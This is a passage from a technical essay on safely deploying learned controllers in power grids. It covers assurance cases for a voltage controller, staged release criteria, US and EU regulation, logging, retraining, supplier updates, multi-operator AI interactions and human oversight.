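To save the operator work, a handover message should therefore list the failed check, the controller's last action, the commands still in progress and the time left. The limits that Bansal and colleagues' safety layer sends back to the learned component would also be useful to a person. An operator learns far more from "Line 12 will exceed its limit in 9 minutes" than from an anomaly score of 133.

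Utilities can keep their operators in practice by running the grid without the learned controller on scheduled days and rehearsing unexpected handovers in a training simulator. The rehearsals also provide the times used in the switching condition. If crews take 15 minutes to regain control in the simulator but the design allows them only 8, the utility has to start handovers earlier or rely on the automatic fallback for longer.

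## Making the case for deployment and keeping it valid

Tests, proofs, a detector and a fallback controller each cover part of a learned controller's safety. Someone still has to judge whether together they justify deploying it. An *assurance case* sets out that judgement in writing. It breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each, so an assessor can look for the claim most likely to be false.

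### An assurance case for a voltage controller

Suppose a utility wants to use a learned controller on a town's local grid. Every five minutes, the controller sets the reactive power of 20 solar inverters to keep customers' voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times the nominal value. After an alarm, each inverter returns to droop control. The main claim, using an invented figure, is that the controller causes a harmful voltage at most once every ten years on average.

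The yearly rate of harm is

R = r + H · (m + (1 − m) · f)

Here r is the rate of harm inside the operating envelope. H is how many times a year conditions leave the envelope in a way that would make the controller do harm if it stayed in charge. The detector fails to catch a share m of those cases in time, and the fallback fails in a share f of the rest.

| Sub-claim | Value | Main evidence | What could make it false |
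|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is rare inside the envelope | r ≤ 0.01 a year | Proofs, simulations, hardware tests | A simulator that gets the grid's response wrong |
| Harmful departures are rare | H ≤ 1 a year | Replays of ten years of load, weather and outages | Changes in the grid since those years |
| The alarm comes in time | m ≤ 5% | Tests with simulated faults | A fault nobody thought to simulate |
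| The fallback works | f ≤ 2% | Timed takeovers on real equipment | A faulty meter that both controllers use |
| The tested version is the one running | Always | Version records, replayed test inputs | An unannounced update from the supplier |

With these values, R is 0.079, so the claim holds by a small margin. Doubling H would raise R to 0.148 and doubling m would raise it to 0.128, and either change would make the claim false. For H, the utility can count past departures in its records, but it has much less evidence for m.

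The claim that the alarm will come in time is therefore the weakest part of the case. By the 3/n rule, showing that m is at most 5% requires 60 harmful departures without a miss, or 60 years of operation at one a year. The evidence has to come from simulated faults, and it covers only faults like those. In Haider and colleagues' robot-arm tests, detectors missed 35% to 48% of dangerous events or caught them too late. With those values of m, the voltage controller would do harm every two to three years.

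Limiting the controller's authority may be a more reliable remedy than a better detector. Suppose the inverters can together add or absorb at most 4 megavars, and each megavar changes the voltage at the far end of the line by 0.005. The worst command then changes it by 0.02. If the transformer alone keeps the voltage between 0.97 and 1.03, no command can push it past a limit, even if the detector misses every unfamiliar condition.

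This argument depends on the figure of 0.005. If the utility reroutes supply through a longer line and the effect doubles, the worst command changes the voltage by 0.04 and can push it to 1.07. But engineers can calculate the effect for each switch position and measure it during operation, which they can't do for faults they haven't imagined. Limiting the controller's authority also limits how much it can improve the voltage.

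An assurance case can also be badly wrong and still look complete. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A utility can guard against this by paying someone outside the project to look for ways each sub-claim could be false.

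### Releasing the controller in stages

Some of the evidence doesn't exist until the controller runs, so the utility has to give the controller authority gradually. The table shows possible criteria for the voltage controller. The numbers are again invented, and a utility should set its own before it sees the results.

| Stage | Entry criteria | Exit criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Written envelope and hazard list; simulator checked against recorded events | 300 simulated years inside the envelope without harm; timely alarms for 95% of harmful simulated faults; hardware tests agree |
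| Shadow running | Final software on the final computer, with no means of sending commands | One year of live data; at most ten false alarms; no unexplained gaps in the log |
| Advice to operators | Trained operators; each proposal shown with its predicted voltages | Three months; a written reason for every rejection; operators catch 18 of 20 deliberately bad proposals |
| Bounded control | Limited authority on one line; successful timed takeovers | One year without harm; the grid's response within 10% of the model's prediction; every takeover in time |
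| Wider control | New assurance case for the added authority; independent review | None: the utility keeps checking the conditions and reduces the controller's authority if one fails |

Shadow running lasts a year because three months would miss most seasonal changes and be too short to measure the rate of false alarms accurately. Even if the detector raised none in three months, the true rate could be as high as about 12 a year.

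Much of today's machine learning in control rooms is at the advice stage. ERCOT describes decision-support systems that give its operators recommendations in real time. This stage produces the first evidence of how the grid responds to the controller's proposals, but operators carry out the proposals they like, so the evidence covers few bad ones. Deliberately bad proposals test whether operators still check the advice. They should appear only in a training simulator, or with a block that stops anyone from carrying them out.

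During bounded control, the utility measures quantities it previously had to assume, such as the voltage change per megavar and how long a takeover takes. A year of bounded control still provides little evidence about rare faults, since only about one harmful departure a year is expected in the example.

### What binding rules cover

The US has no general rule for how a utility should approve such a controller. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards, but mostly for the high-voltage bulk power system. State commissions oversee local distribution grids, and many base their voltage rules on the standard ANSI C84.1, which normally requires the voltage at a customer's connection to stay within 5% of its nominal value. The utility has to meet that requirement whatever software it uses.

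A controller on the bulk power system may also come under NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) security standards. FERC, the federal regulator, describes these standards as results-based and says they don't specify a technology or method. NERC has begun to examine whether they are sufficient. *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists AI among the emerging risks NERC evaluated them against.

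The newest mandatory rules treat AI as a customer of the grid. On 16 July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file standards for data centres and other computational loads by the end of the year, according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the proposals passed their final ballot in October but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. They would apply to loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC's May 2026 guideline on large loads is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects*, 2026).

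These rules set no procedure for approving a learned controller, but the loads they cover can invalidate its training data. NERC has observed large customers cutting their demand within seconds, as well as rapid oscillations. Records from before those customers arrived contain no similar events for a controller to learn from.

The European Union's AI Act goes further and classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists by sector, including electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

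Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. They must also make the system resilient to errors and faults, and the act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. For electricity, suppliers assess their own compliance and need no outside certifier. They must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it.

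It's unclear whether the voltage controller would be high-risk. The act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people or property. But its preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure and aren't needed for it to function. An ordinary controller fits the definition better than the preamble's description. A utility that limits the controller's authority has a stronger argument that a controller failure endangers nobody, but it should record that reasoning before a regulator asks.

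### What official advice asks for

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the most detailed official advice on AI in industrial control. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with other US agencies and partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary.

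CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example if the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. It also advises them to limit the AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Testing should begin on dedicated test equipment, then move to realistic hardware, and only then to production. CISA and its partner agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments.

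The agencies leave the thresholds to the operator. For the voltage controller, the utility might limit immediate harm by returning to droop control if any customer's voltage stays outside 0.96 to 1.04 for two readings. To catch a slow decline, it might also return to droop control if replays show that droop would have done better for a whole week.

CISA prefers designs that push data out of the control network without giving AI systems lasting access back in. This recommendation suits advisory tools, such as forecasting systems, better than controllers, which have to send commands. A utility that follows it would therefore run the controller inside the control network and keep the supplier's cloud service out of the control loop.

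NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations informs operators but, like any NERC white paper, is not an enforceable standard. NIST, the US standards institute, plans a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the concept note for the guide, gives examples of desirable features, including monitoring for changes "outside verified regions of validity" and optimisers that degrade gracefully while alerting their supervisors. These are close to the operating envelope and the fallback, but the two-page note doesn't explain how to build or test either.

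ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report published in 2024, covers AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that only runs alongside one. It also distinguishes technology that existing safety standards can handle from technology that needs other methods. A utility could use the first distinction to keep the neural network out of the safety function and leave that function to conventional protection. The report contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC designed the TS 22440 series to follow it with requirements, guidance and examples. These are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

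The US power industry is developing its own method. In August 2026, the research institute EPRI (2026) announced SAFERai.power, an initiative to produce a risk framework, templates for evidence from suppliers and utilities, and an open-source assessment tool. The framework will cover failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC, PJM and the Midwestern grid operator MISO among the founding members, so the templates could become common practice without a law requiring them. EPRI has not yet described the pass marks a system would have to meet.

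### No official number for detection

Neither CISA's guidance nor NIST's concept note sets a minimum detection rate for unfamiliar conditions, a maximum false-alarm rate or a maximum delay. The AI Act requires suppliers to state their system's accuracy but gives no figure for detection. CISA comes closest by telling operators to understand their expected false alarms and missed cases, and to compare false alarms with the base rate of true ones. It also says current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, not industrial control.

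A rule requiring each utility to publish how well its controllers detect faults would be more useful than a single pass mark for every controller. The utility would report the missed-detection rate on a named set of faults, the number of false alarms per year, and the detection delay compared with the time available to respond. An assessor could then dispute the list of faults as well as the result. With a single pass mark, a supplier could pass by testing only drastic faults, and the mark would ignore differences in how much harm a failure would cause.

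### Logging and slow drift

To check whether the assurance case still holds, the utility needs to record every reading, command and detector score, along with the software version and which controller was in charge. Two hundred readings every five minutes come to about 21 million numbers a year, or less than 200 megabytes, so the utility doesn't need to save space by keeping only the alarms. CISA adds that the AI should have its own identity in the logs, so that an investigator can distinguish its commands from those of operators and other machines.

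The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs of high-risk systems. That is too short for a grid, because engineers need more than a year of records to compare this August with last August.

Slow drift can also escape a detector that engineers keep recalibrating. Suppose the effect of each megavar shrinks by 1% a month as equipment changes, and engineers recalibrate the detector every month on recent data. The change between recalibrations is only about 1%, but after three years the effect is 30% smaller than when the utility approved the controller. The monitor therefore also needs to compare current data and measured responses with a fixed baseline from the time of approval.

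### When to retrain

The utility should write down in advance what will trigger a review. For the voltage controller, triggers could include a new solar park, a rebuilt line, a measured response that differs from the approved value by more than 10%, or more than 100 hours under the fallback in a year. Reviewers first look for the cause. If a meter is drifting, the utility should repair it, because retraining on its readings would teach the controller that the error is normal.

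A controller that keeps the voltage between 0.99 and 1.01 per unit all year produces almost no data at 0.95. If engineers retrain it only on that year's data, it may lose its ability to recover from a low voltage. They can prevent this by keeping older data and simulated emergencies in the training set.

A retrained network has new weights, so it is a new controller, even if its name and purpose are the same. The earlier proofs and test runs apply only to the old controller, and a detector that measures distances inside the old network no longer matches the retrained one. Retraining can improve average performance while making the controller worse in some rare situation, so the utility has to repeat the old tests as well as add new ones.

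| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that can usually stay |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Proofs, simulations, detector calibration, shadow running | Hazard list, checks of the simulator |
| New meters or communication links | Tests of delays and faulty readings, detector calibration | Proofs of output limits over the same inputs |
| Rebuilt or extended grid | Envelope, simulator, proofs about the grid's response, fallback tests | Tests of the computer hardware |
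| New alarm threshold | False-alarm, missed-detection and delay figures | Proofs about the policy |

Frequent retraining also keeps field evidence from building up. If the utility replaces the network every month, each version gets at most one month of service. A month without a failure supports only an upper bound of about 36 failures a year, compared with 3 for a year without a failure. A controller that learns continuously has no fixed version to test, so it would need a different kind of argument, such as a strict limit on its authority.

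### Updates from the supplier

Utilities often buy a controller rather than build it, and the supplier may want to update it at any time. NERC's standard CIP-010 is a model for handling these updates. For medium- and high-impact systems on the bulk grid, it requires utilities to record the installed software, authorise each change, and check afterwards that the affected security controls still work. They must also test changes to high-impact systems before making them.

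These checks protect the system against intrusion but don't measure how well a new network controls voltage. Someone could also treat a file of new weights as data instead of software and leave it out of the record. A utility should list the weights as a controlled item with their own fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does. Gaps may be largest in low-impact control systems, which have the lightest security requirements. Georgoulis's *CIP Roadmap* reports NERC's finding that the grid increasingly depends on these systems.

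A replay test can separate harmless updates from important ones. The utility stores 10,000 past inputs, including emergencies, and runs them through the controller before and after the update. If the supplier has only patched the surrounding software and every output is identical, the evidence about the policy still applies, but the utility should retest timing. If any output differs, the utility has to treat the update as a new controller. Even tiny rounding differences matter for a switching policy, because they can change which of two nearly tied actions it chooses.

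If the network runs in the supplier's cloud, the utility also needs a contract that forbids the supplier from changing it without notice. CISA advises operators to ask suppliers for details of any embedded AI, for a way to switch it off, and for notice when the supplier finds that it can act inappropriately. NERC is considering a new "100-series" of security standards for cloud and third-party systems, which could affect such contracts, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026).

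Under the AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new assessment. Changes that the supplier planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. A supplier could therefore specify in advance which data it will retrain on and which tests the new version must pass.

### When other operators adopt AI

The grid can also change when other companies install their own controllers. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) explored a version of this problem in the RAND simulations mentioned at the start, described in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. They adapted a game in which some players run generators and others, called load aggregators, decide how much demand to take on. Each player seeks its own profit, but all pay a large penalty if total generation and demand don't match.

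In each round, communication faults cut some players off, and the program picks one player at random to change its choice if it is still connected. The player selects action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T · u(a)) / Σ exp(T · u(a′))

where u is the payoff and a high T makes the best action more likely. Poor actions remain possible. An action whose payoff is lower by 5/T still gets 0.7% of the best action's probability, so over 1,000 rounds somebody will probably choose one like it.

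In the main experiment, players with AI could choose any action, while players without it could choose only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 players of each type, and in two further tests to six players of only one type. They ran each case 50 times for 1,000 rounds and measured the players' combined payoff, which had a best value close to zero.

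With one adopter of each type, the system approached the best value slowly. With a few more (the paper gives three of each type in one place and six in another), it got there faster and stayed fairly stable. As adoption rose further, more runs fell to a much worse state, at about −4.5 million, and did not return to the best value.

The decline came from rare bad choices. A player with AI could make a very large wrong move, and the next player often couldn't compensate, either because that player was the wrong type or because its options were too limited. Players without AI made only small mistakes, which others could easily correct. RAND's public summary stresses that operators without AI struggled to respond, but in the working paper their caution also helped keep the system stable.

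AI players also decided more often, lost communication less often and chose the best action more reliably, but these advantages did not cause such a decline. When Tapia and colleagues left AI players these advantages but restricted them to nearby actions, the runs settled at about −970,000. Restricting the size of each move prevented the collapse to the much worse bad state, but it made the normal result worse than the roughly −15,000 reached with few unrestricted adopters.

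This is weak evidence about real grids. The working paper has had no formal peer review, covers one algorithm, and did not fully reproduce the results of the model it builds on. Its simulations include no overloaded lines or cascading failures. Its AI players know the payoff of every action and occasionally choose a bad one by chance, so the simulations don't test how a neural network handles unfamiliar inputs. The results support limiting how far a controller can move in one step, but they can't show what share of AI-enabled operators a real grid could tolerate.

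The danger for learned controllers is easier to see in a smaller example. Suppose n identical controllers respond to the same voltage deviation x, and each corrects a share g of it. After one step, the deviation is

x′ = (1 − n · g) · x

If g is 0.6, one controller reduces the deviation to 40% of its size. Two controllers overshoot slightly and leave 20%, in the opposite direction. Three leave 80%, also in the opposite direction, so the voltage swings back and forth for some time before it settles. With four, each swing is 1.4 times as large as the last. Each controller would have passed its tests alone, and none has changed since.

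Adding other controllers changes the dynamics for the first one. Its command is meant to remove 60% of the deviation, but with four controllers the voltage moves four times as far. A dynamics model should detect this, though perhaps only after the swings have begun. Specifying the number of other controllers in the envelope is safer, but the utility has to know about them to do that. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system and create test environments where companies can try it first.

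### Who keeps the final decision

Many officials and grid operators want people to make the final decision. CISA writes that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and Tapia and colleagues recommend either human oversight or confining AI to non-critical positions. A person can know things that meters don't measure, such as whether a repair crew is working near a line. A person can also be held accountable for the decision, and making decisions keeps operators in practice in case the controller fails.

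The argument against requiring human approval is that some events happen too fast for a person to respond. RAND's summary, which itself calls for human oversight, describes AI as creating a grid that operates by the second, much faster than operators can respond. Morgan Lewis reports that NERC makes a similar point about large loads, whose rapid swings leave operators little to no room to respond in real time. A controller that had to wait for approval during such an event would in practice do nothing.

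But the need for speed supports automation in general, without favouring a learned controller. Protective relays and droop control already act without human approval, and engineers can analyse their rules in advance. A learned controller needs a further justification, such as better results than a simple rule at the same speed. The voltage controller issues a command every five minutes, so the problem is more often the number of decisions than their speed. An operator who took two minutes to check each of the 288 commands a day would need 9.6 hours, and most operators would soon approve them without looking.

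People can make the final decisions about the voltage controller in advance, by choosing its operating envelope, the limits on its authority and the conditions for withdrawing it. Approving each command adds little when no command can push the voltage past a limit and the next one can reverse it. If a switching action could start a cascade and there are minutes to spare, an operator should check it in a simulator before approving it. If there isn't time, a conventional rule that engineers have already analysed is the better choice until a learned rule has evidence at least as strong.
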